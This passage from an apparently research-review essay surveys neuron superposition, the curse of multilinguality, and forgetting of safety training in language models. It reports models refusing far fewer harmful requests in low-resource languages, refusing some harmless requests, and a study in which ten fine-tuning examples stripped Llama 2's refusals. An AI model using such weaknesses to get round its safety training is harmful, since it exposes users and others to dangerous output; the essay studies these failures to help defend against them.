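Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped find the original evidence, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 to poor architecture and weak tools. With an improved architecture of the same size, trained on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive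 and negative activity, taken separately) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents these as rough figures that depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John", which is part of the tool's name and the author's. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

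Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The same summary cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Researchers also disagree about how many neurons matter at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of one Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for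 each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Counting the neurons that respond to only one feature doesn't show how much superposition there is, because superposition depends on whether feature directions overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, each on its own neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions still don't overlap. Features that have their own neurons may also overlap elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that features probably share directions in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons, where the interference would create too much noise. Llama's 128,000 output directions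 are consistent with that position.

The way loss falls with model width is also evidence for overlap. Liu and colleagues (2025) predict that under strong superposition, loss is inversely proportional to width, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. They measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open language models. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show that interference is the cause.

The dispute affects what a shortage of capacity should look like. When Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but did not combine unrelated things. If refusal works the same way, a small language model would confuse one kind of harm with another, or a harmful request with a harmless one that resembles it. If unrelated features are superposed, its refusals could also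 fail because of something unrelated to harm.

### Evidence on safety failures

Researchers have tested the link between superposition and failure most directly with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network gets them wrong, though a person would see no relevant difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition and made the networks easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Training on attacked inputs made the networks more robust and reduced superposition, and networks without that training had about twice as much interference between features.

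For ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody has a method for changing superposition directly in such a network. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the classifier's activity from a few directions at a time. They treated a better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition. Reconstructions were better for robust classifiers. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation, but robust training changes many things about a network, so this is much weaker evidence than the toy results.

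Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap more tightly. Their synthetic networks had to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Robustness fell steadily as they added classes without adding dimensions. They also derived the most effective attack from the overlaps alone, and the attacks found by a standard search pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). Attacks carried over to a second network 98% of the time when the training data forced both networks into the same arrangement of features, and 5% of the time when it allowed the arrangements to differ.

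Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. On a task with ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. This correlation concerns the pattern of side effects, not how often attacks succeed. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but do not claim that it is necessary.

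The synthetic results are evidence for a capacity mechanism, since the researchers changed the number of features per dimension and robustness changed with it. But they concern wrong classifications, not refusals, and an attack changes the input rather than the parameters. The results may be relevant to prompts designed to get past refusal, but they do little to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data, which changes the parameters, weakens refusal.

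Superposition could also help to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. If the feature that the narrow task strengthens overlaps with features for other bad behaviour, training could strengthen those too, though this is a conjecture. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with those of the original models, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Reuse gives a narrow change a way to spread even without a shortage of dimensions, because a neuron with a single, general function would spread the change just as well.

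If a model's refusals depend on a few directions, harmless training that moves overlapping features could disrupt those refusals. Researchers could test this by measuring how much the features each harmless dataset activates overlap with the refusal directions, then checking whether the datasets with the most overlap do the most damage. Because related features can overlap even when a model has dimensions to spare, they would also have to repeat the experiment at several model widths. Only damage that shrinks as width increases would suggest that limited capacity is the cause.

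## Languages competing for one model

Languages are probably the best-studied case of behaviours competing within one model, because researchers can add them one at a time and score each with the same test. Capacity here means the number of parameters, except in one theoretical result, where it means the number of dimensions.

Adding languages to a model of fixed size at first improves its performance on each of them and then worsens it. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. The early gain comes from transfer between languages. For example, a model trained on Spanish text also learns something about Portuguese. The later loss looks like the competition between common and rare tasks, with each language using capacity that another could use.

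The name comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained models of the same size on up to 100 languages and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved performance, especially in low-resource languages, which have little text online. Beyond that, performance fell in all languages, and overall accuracy dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

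Widening the 30-language model raised its performance to that of the 7-language model, which suggests that limited capacity had caused at least part of the loss. But a wider model also learns more from the same text, so this result doesn't fully separate a shortage of parameters from a shortage of data. The 100-language model still lagged after widening, which Conneau and colleagues attributed to its vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, shared by all 100 languages.

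### A scaling law for the number of languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the curse more precisely. They trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of up to 50 languages in equal shares, and fitted a formula for the loss on any one language:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens in the language being tested. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. When K = 1, the formula reduces to the standard one that Huang and colleagues started from.

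The fitted value of φ is 0.11, so doubling the number of languages raises the middle term, which reflects limited capacity, by about 8%. The value of ψ is −0.04, so doubling also lowers the last term, which reflects limited data, by about 3%, because text in other languages partly makes up for missing text in this one. Going from 1 language to 50 raises the capacity term by 54% and lowers the data term by 14%.

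A developer who wants to multiply the number of languages by r without increasing the loss on any of them uses the least compute by multiplying the parameters by r^(φ/α) and the total training tokens by r^(1 + ψ/β). For four times as many languages, Longpre and colleagues calculate that the model must be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as many tokens. The multipliers for doubling the number of languages are the square roots of these, because quadrupling is doubling twice.

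| What must grow | Twice as many languages | Four times as many languages |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | × 1.18 | × 1.40 |
| Total training tokens | × 1.66 | × 2.74 |
| Tokens per language | × 0.83 | × 0.69 |
| Training compute | × 1.96 | × 3.84 |

A 7-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 8.3 billion parameters to serve twice as many languages equally well, which is a modest increase. Compute nearly doubles, but it would also double if the developer kept the model the same size and gave each new language as much text as the old ones had. With the fitted constants, this works almost as well as enlarging the model if the model started with an efficient balance of size and data, because the rise in the capacity term and the fall in the data term nearly cancel.

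If the total amount of text can't grow, however, each language gets half as much, and the same constants imply that the model must be slightly more than twice as large to compensate. Much of the curse in this formula therefore comes from having less text per language. The capacity term matters more for a small model trained on an enormous amount of text, because it makes up more of that model's remaining loss.

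Interference also depends on which languages share the model. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on two languages with models trained on one, and scored how much the second language affected learning of the first. Zero means no effect, and a negative score means the second language slowed learning. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. Interference was smaller in larger models.

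### Keeping the text per language fixed

If scarce text causes much of the curse, the curse should fade when each language keeps the same amount of text. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it did. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. In further runs, they added languages without reducing the text for the existing ones, whose loss also stayed stable.

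This test put little strain on the models' capacity. When the languages are in their natural proportions, the rarest of the 400 contribute very little text. The models were also trained on only about 33 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 800 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so they may have had spare capacity.

In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) applied a similar control to fine-tuning. They trained five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems or on API calling (writing correct commands for other software). They used the same number of translated examples for each language and trained for up to six passes through the data. Across 220 runs with up to ten languages, accuracy generally rose or held steady as languages were added. The only clear decline was on API calling in the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, whose accuracy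 fell slightly after four or five languages.

The smallest model's slight decline on one task is weak evidence of a capacity shortage, and the same model showed no such decline in mathematics. The pattern does match what a shortage should produce, since the data per language was held constant and only the smallest model got worse.

The decline is much larger in a tiny model. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a network of 1.49 million parameters to correct informal spellings, such as "tmrw" for "tomorrow", in up to twelve languages. The score is 1 for perfect correction and 0 for leaving the text alone. The average score over ten languages peaked at 0.316 when the network trained on two languages and fell about 40%, to 0.191, when it trained on twelve. Rahbar excluded Spanish and Italian from this average because the network damaged more words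 in each than it repaired. Both improved as Rahbar added other languages, probably because their own training data contained so few corrections.

Rahbar then capped the total training data, so that a network with twelve languages saw no more examples than a network with one. The decline grew to about 52%. Rahbar concludes that the amount of data does not explain the curse, but the cap also left each language with far fewer examples, which could itself have made the decline steeper. The uncapped runs are stronger evidence, because each language kept all its examples and performance still fell.

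Even there, the languages did not get equal amounts of training. Training stopped after at most 8,000 batches of 256 tokens, enough for 58 passes through the English data alone but only 7 through the data for all twelve languages. Rahbar acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of fewer parameters per language from the effects of interference or less training. Repeating the experiment with larger networks would help, since Rahbar tested only one size.

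### How many dimensions languages need

A theoretical result suggests that languages need not use much of a model's capacity, at least when capacity is measured in dimensions. *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that represents each concept in each language as a list of numbers. It requires that the similarities between concepts have the same order in every language, and that each word lie closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning.

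They meet both conditions by attaching a short language vector u to a shared concept vector z, which has length 1:

x = (z, u) / √(1 + r²)

Here r is the length of u. Two concepts c and d in the same language share the same u, so their similarity becomes

(cos(z_c, z_d) + r²) / (1 + r²)

This brings the similarities closer together but doesn't change their order. The language vectors must differ enough to tell the languages apart but be similar enough to keep translations close. The number of vectors that meet both conditions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the dimensions needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues prove that 30 extra dimensions, less than 1% of Llama 3 8B's dimensions, are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly the number spoken in the world.

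The proof covers only how a model arranges meanings. It assumes that all languages share the same concepts, and it doesn't count the parameters needed to store each language's words and grammar. Training may also fail to find such an arrangement. Bafna and colleagues trained small four-layer networks on 10 to 100 languages under eight combinations of data and scoring choices. The arrangement of meanings deteriorated under four of these combinations. Under the other four, the languages being scored generally still had plenty of training text.

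### Refusal in different languages

None of these experiments measured refusal, which varies widely between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Deng and colleagues that requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as requests in high-resource ones, even when the user had no harmful intent.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto measured the gap in three models released in 2024. They translated a set of harmful and harmless requests into 23 languages, and called a language low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

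| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource languages (%) | Harmful requests refused, low-resource languages (%) | Harmless requests refused, low-resource languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

Medium-resource languages averaged 78.9%, so most of the fall is among low-resource languages. The averages also obscure cases like Yoruba and Amharic, where Qwen's refusals had almost nothing to do with whether a request was harmful. It refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba, and 4.4% and 5.4% respectively in Amharic.

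Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found an even wider range in the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

Newer models differ considerably in how safely they respond across languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers ten models that could call outside tools. When replying to harmful requests without calling a tool, Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful replies in any of seven languages, while Gemma-4-31B's rate of harmful replies reached 24.5% in Igbo. However, Qwen did produce harmful content after calling a tool. Some smaller models gave few harmful replies partly because they could not understand the request. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful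 requests in English and 35–55% in four West African languages, but it used only 14 requests per language, so a single answer moves the rate by 7 percentage points.

### Capacity, safety data or transfer

A model might refuse less often in Swahili because it lacks the capacity to learn refusal in every language, because its training data contained too few refusals in Swahili, or because the refusal mechanism it learned in other languages doesn't activate properly on Swahili text.

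Parameter count can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 2 9B is only slightly larger than Llama 3.1 8B, yet it refused more than twice as many harmful requests in low-resource languages. The two models also differed in training data and safety training, either of which could matter more than size.

Other abilities may suffer more than refusal. Aziz and colleagues also gave the models a multilingual exam with four possible answers per question. In Amharic, Gemma scored 23.1%, no better than guessing, but still refused 72.7% of harmful requests and only 14.4% of harmless ones. It was therefore further above chance at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than at answering exam questions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers used the exam only to check that their repair did no damage, and the question format may have lowered the scores.

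The best evidence for poor transfer comes from models' internal activity. Aziz and colleagues averaged a model's activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones in ten high-resource languages, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for harmfulness. They scored each request by how far its activity extended along that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 85% of the time. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses.

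The researchers then added a mechanism that strengthened this signal for requests it classified as harmful and removed it for the others. They set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. Without changing the model's parameters, this raised refusal of harmful requests in low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless requests from 9.8% to 12.7%. The model therefore very probably already had the capacity to refuse in those languages.

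The control did not fix every failure, and the main cause of the remaining failures differed between Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, 94% of them were harmful requests that the control had classified as harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the control had classified correctly but the model answered anyway.

Ivanova's measurements offer some contrary evidence. She scored how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separate inside the model, on a scale where 1 means two tight, distant groups and values near 0 mean heavy overlap. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Yoruba 0.085, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046. Both studies can be right, because two groups may overlap heavily overall and still differ consistently along one direction. But strengthening a signal helps only if the model has a usable one, and it may not understand enough of a request in Bashkir for that. The cause would then be too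 little text or too little capacity for the language as a whole.

Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian, one of the medium-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian uses the Arabic one. The high rate of harmful answers in Tajik would fit Longpre and colleagues' finding that languages with different scripts help each other less, though one language isn't enough to establish that.

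Neither study of refusal varied the amount of safety data in a language, so a shortage of such data remains a possible explanation. Dhaliwal and colleagues' results on other skills suggest that the amount of training data in a language matters. Adding a second language to English training raised median accuracy in that language by 9.3 points on API calling and 8.4 on mathematics, while the gains in languages missing from the training data were only 3.4 and 1.6 points. If refusal behaves similarly, safety examples in Swahili would improve refusal in Swahili more than further examples in French would.

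Their design could distinguish between the three explanations if it included refusals. If capacity is the problem, a larger model trained on the same data should have a smaller gap, and adding refusals in one language to a small model should weaken some other behaviour. If safety data is the problem, adding refusals in the language should help at every model size without weakening other behaviours. If poor transfer is the problem, the model should still contain a usable harmfulness signal even where it fails to refuse, as Aziz and colleagues found in many cases.

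### Adding a language after safety training

Developers often add a language by training an existing model further. Longpre and colleagues found that for a 2-billion-parameter model, this usually gives better results than training from scratch if the training budget is below about 144 billion tokens. Their starting models had no safety training, but many of the models that developers adapt have had it.

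Foroutan and colleagues found that when new languages were added partway through pretraining, loss on the earlier languages rose at each transition and then recovered. The earlier languages stayed in the mixture, so the model kept training on them. A safety-trained model that continues training on ordinary text in a new language sees no examples of refusal. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) confirms that harmless fine-tuning can erode refusal, so adapting a model to a new language probably will too. That would not prove that the languages compete for capacity, because a copy of the model trained on the same amount of harmless English text might show just as much erosion.

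The effect in the new language is harder to predict. Further training could weaken the refusal mechanism, but better Tajik might help the model detect more harmful requests. It would also make the model's answers more competent, so adaptation could raise the refusal rate in Tajik while making the remaining harmful answers more dangerous.

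## Forgetting when one task is trained after another

Adapting a safety-trained model to a new language is a case of sequential training, in which a model learns one task and then trains on another without seeing the first again. In the standard explanation, which does not include capacity, how much the first task suffers depends on how far the later training moves the parameters and how steeply the first task's loss rises when they move.

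### The curvature bound

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, set out the derivation. Let θ be the parameters at the end of training on the old task, L the old task's loss, and Δ the change that later training makes to the parameters. For a small change,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the old loss, and H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which describes how quickly that gradient changes as the parameters move. If training on the old task has reached a minimum, g is zero and the middle term vanishes. The rise in the old loss is then

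forgetting ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ × λ_max × ‖Δ‖²

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the parameters moved and λ_max, the sharpness, is the largest curvature in any direction.

Suppose fine-tuning moves the parameters by a distance of 0.1. If the sharpness is 20, the old loss can rise by at most ½ × 20 × 0.1² = 0.1. If the sharpness is 200, it can rise by at most 1. The limit is proportional to the sharpness and to the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples it.

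An update does the maximum damage only if it points along the steepest direction. If the curvature is 200 in one direction and 2 in another, a step of 0.1 in the flatter direction raises the loss by only 0.01. In a model with billions of parameters, a random update would be almost at right angles to the steepest direction, so Mirzadeh and colleagues warn that the bound is usually loose. But real updates aren't random, and if two tasks rely on the same parameters, training on one may well move them along the other's steep directions.

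They tested the idea on small networks that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Some training settings, such as randomly switching off units, favour flat minima. Forgetting was about an eighth as large when both tasks used these settings as when only the second did.

### Does the bound hold in language models?

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the estimate ½ ΔᵀHΔ with the measured damage in 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. The estimate was usually too high, so it works as a rough upper limit. It was close when the fine-tuning used small steps and became less accurate as the steps grew.

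They also changed the sharpness deliberately, using sharpness-aware minimization, which steers training towards flat regions by computing each update from the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. They compared a model with standard pretraining to one pretrained with this method. After both had learned code equally well through fine-tuning, loss on ordinary text had risen by about 0.5 in the first and by 0.1 in the second. In a 1-billion-parameter model, using the method for only the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 35% after fine-tuning on general instruction data, but did not reduce it after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

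The flatter models had the same number of parameters as the standard ones, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the difference. The standard models did forget more as pretraining went on, which would also be expected if they were running out of capacity. But the flatter models forgot less even when both kinds had reached the same pretraining loss, so running out of capacity is at most part of the reason.

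The derivation assumes that the model has finished learning the old task, so it drops the term for the slope of the old task's loss. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) examines small image classifiers that had learned the old task to an average accuracy of 97–99% in three setups and only 78% in a fourth. When forgetting was slow, the leftover gradient on the old task was 4–7% as large as the new task's gradient in the first three setups and 94% as large in the fourth, where the slope term made up more than half of the estimated damage. A safety behaviour that a model has only partly learned could therefore be fragile even where the loss has low curvature.

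### Swapping the order of safety and skill

The order-swapping experiment by Ung and colleagues is still the most direct test of whether safety is forgotten more easily than capabilities. It covered every pairing of three safety tasks with three capability tasks.

Besides ToxiGenQA, the safety tasks were BBQ and SaFeRDialogues. BBQ consists of questions designed to expose social stereotypes. Some don't give enough information to answer, so the correct response is "can't answer". SaFeRDialogues trains a model to respond gracefully when someone points out that it has said something unsafe. The capability tasks were ARC, CommonsenseQA 2.0 and the older CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question.

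| Pair of tasks | Points the safety task lost when trained first | Points the capability task lost when trained first |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ and ARC | 43.45 | 1.02 |
| BBQ and CommonsenseQA | 46.85 | 16.87 |
| BBQ and CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 13.52 | 7.37 |
| ToxiGenQA and ARC | 6.87 | 0.10 |
| ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA | 3.98 | −0.05 |
| ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.05 | 9.29 |
| SaFeRDialogues and ARC | 3.21 | 0.38 |
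| SaFeRDialogues and CommonsenseQA | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| SaFeRDialogues and CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 4.36 | −1.00 |

The safety task lost more points than the capability task in all nine pairs, with an average loss of 17.9 compared with 3.8, but three pairs account for about 80% of the safety losses. SaFeRDialogues scores barely fell, and training on BBQ after CommonsenseQA lowered the CommonsenseQA score by nearly 17 points.

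Measuring scores relative to guessing changes one of the nine results. BBQ has three options, so guessing earns 33%. After training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, 79% of the above-guessing score on BBQ remained, while 33% of that on CommonsenseQA 2.0 remained after training on BBQ. The second figure is again imprecise, but CommonsenseQA 2.0, the capability task, seems to have been forgotten more. The original contrast still holds for BBQ and ARC, where a third of the above-guessing score remained on BBQ and 98% on ARC.

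The model that learned ARC first and BBQ second finished with 76% on ARC and 98% on BBQ, so a single 7-billion-parameter model can do both. The 43-point loss when the tasks were reversed therefore comes from the order of training, not from a lack of capacity.

### Sharpness or answer format

Ung and colleagues suspected that training on the safety tasks had ended at sharper minima. They estimated λ_max, a measure of sharpness, on 50 training examples after the first task and found it markedly higher for BBQ and ToxiGenQA than for the capability tasks. SaFeRDialogues, the safety task that was forgotten least, had a lower λ_max. Across tasks, sharpness accounted for 85% of the variance in average forgetting.

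This is what the bound predicts, but the correlation rests on six tasks, two of which stand out. Sharpness also can't explain why forgetting differed between experiments that began from the same model. The model trained on BBQ had the same sharpness whichever task came next, yet its BBQ performance fell 47 points after training on CommonsenseQA and 14 after CommonsenseQA 2.0. Losses on ToxiGenQA ranged from 4 to 38 points. The size and direction of the second update must matter a great deal. Raising the learning rate for the second task increased forgetting, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports the same pattern in other language models.

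The format of the answers may explain more. BBQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA all ask for a letter, while ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0 both have two possible answers. The three biggest losses in the table come from pairs with matching formats. Ung and colleagues suggest that a shared format may have helped the model keep its capabilities, but it could also have made the model's way of answering the old task easier to overwrite.

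BBQ shows how this could work. ARC questions always have a right answer among the options, so training on ARC probably discourages the model from choosing "can't answer", which is the correct choice for ambiguous BBQ questions. Half of the BBQ training questions were ambiguous. If half of the test questions were too, a model that had lost only the habit of choosing "can't answer" would score around 50%. The BBQ scores were 54.6% after ARC and 51.2% after CommonsenseQA. Ung and colleagues also report that the model generally did well on BBQ questions with enough information and much worse on ambiguous ones.

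If that reading is right, the study's most dramatic result reflects the loss of one habit and is only weak evidence about safety knowledge in general. The loss would still be worrying, since admitting that a question can't be answered is similar to declining to answer it.

Pretraining may also have helped the model with the capability tasks, since ARC and CommonsenseQA draw on general knowledge. Choosing "can't answer" in response to a loaded question was probably newer to the model.

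None of the three safety tasks measures refusal. SaFeRDialogues is the closest, because the model writes a free reply, but a toxicity classifier scored the replies, and a model can be polite without refusing anything. The datasets were supposed to be equal in size, but the appendix lists 6,306 training examples for SaFeRDialogues, nearly three times as many as for any other task. If the appendix is right, the extra data might be why this task held up so well. All the results come from Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, so it's hard to know how far they apply to current models.

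### Uneven losses between groups

BBQ and ToxiGenQA label the demographic group that each example concerns, so Ung and colleagues could check whether the losses were even across groups. They define biased forgetting as a group's loss minus the average loss. The largest value, 10.09 points, came from training on ToxiGenQA and then CommonsenseQA 2.0. With 13 groups, some group will almost always lose more than average, so the size of the gap alone is weak evidence of bias.

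The consistency of the ranking is better evidence. On ToxiGenQA, statements about Muslims had the largest loss after each of the three capability tasks, and statements about Jewish and Native American people were also among the five worst affected. The order of groups after ARC agreed fairly well with the order after CommonsenseQA (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well with the order after CommonsenseQA 2.0 (0.46). On BBQ, questions about age and disability were among the most affected, and questions about religion were among the least.

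The researchers included the same number of examples for each group in the safety data, so a group's frequency there can't be the reason. The reason might be how often and in what context each group appeared in pretraining, but the researchers didn't measure that.

### Hidden or erased

In Ung and colleagues' experiments, a third round of training with only 5% of the safety data, or about 110 examples for most tasks, restored accuracy almost to its original level. Later studies have tested more carefully whether the underlying ability survives training on another task.

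In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) first trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant. Its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought the score back to about 99%.

To find out whether knowledge can survive such a collapse, they pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. At various points during this second task, they retrained a copy of the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers did not appear in the retraining data. Even the copy made at the end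 of the task got 96% right, so the model had retained almost all the facts.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) explains how a model can lose facts and then recall them again. Palit, Draye and colleagues pretrained a model on two sets of invented people, A and B, whose facts had different ranges of possible answers. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's range. Recall of facts about A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

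At first, the model improves fastest on the new people by shifting every internal representation towards B's answers. This also shifts the representations of A's facts, because all the questions have something in common. Those representations keep their positions relative to each other, but the shared shift masks the differences between them. The network also normalizes its activity, rescaling it to a fixed size, so a large shared shift leaves less of the signal for individual facts. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift starts to hurt them too, and further training removes it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up and cause the slow, lasting decline. When the new answers came from both ranges, there was no collapse, only the slow decline.

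Palit and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the shared push, which eliminated the collapse. The finding supports the view that disturbed access causes the sudden loss and overwriting causes the gradual one.

The collapse in BBQ performance looks similar, because every ARC example pushes the model towards a definite answer. Harmless fine-tuning could weaken refusal in the same way, since nearly all its examples reward answering. Both comparisons are guesses, because Palit and colleagues studied only the recall of facts.

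### What ordinary post-training removes

Training on one narrow task after another is an artificial test, because developers usually mix many kinds of data. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examines how training on such mixtures affects a model's existing abilities. It uses 12 public benchmarks to compare nearly 30 models with the versions they were trained from.

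Their method follows individual questions. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. It may have got 15% of the questions newly wrong and 5% newly right, in which case the average hides a third of the loss. They also subtract the changes that guessing would produce. For questions with k options, the expected share of lucky guesses that later turn into errors is

(share wrong before) × (share wrong after) / (k − 1)

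With four options, that is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 2% of the questions, which leaves a true loss of 13%.

The table gives their results for instruction tuning, the stage that trains a pretrained model to follow requests. The figures are percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing.

| Ability | Qwen2.5 7B, lost | Qwen2.5 7B, gained | Llama 3.1 8B, lost | Llama 3.1 8B, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
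| Mathematics | 4.2 | 19.0 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Logic | 8.4 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 | 11.9 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| General knowledge | 15.0 | 7.5 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Culture | 16.5 | 5.2 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| All groups | 8.2 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

Mathematics and logic improve, while general knowledge and culture get worse. The culture category has only two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films. Training on step-by-step reasoning produced a similar pattern with larger gains. Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting overall than earlier research on sequential training had suggested.

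Much of the change may be in how models answer. Harmon and colleagues attribute many of the gains to better instruction-following rather than new knowledge. Some losses are equally superficial. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program, or gave a number when the question asked for a letter.

Larger models generally lost less. During instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost about 17% of what it had known, and the 32-billion-parameter version lost about 9%. A shortage of capacity would produce this trend, but so could other differences between the models. The trend also did not hold in the general knowledge group, where the larger model lost more.

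Harmon and colleagues also tracked how instruction-tuned models answered a group of safety and truthfulness questions. When Qwen2.5 7B Instruct was trained further into four reasoning models, it lost between 15% and 28% of what it had known in this group, and between 12% and 28% across all groups. The safety group was therefore no more fragile than the others. But these were multiple-choice questions about subjects such as moral disputes, business ethics and common misconceptions, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still comply with a harmful request.

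### Whether the last thing learned is the first to go

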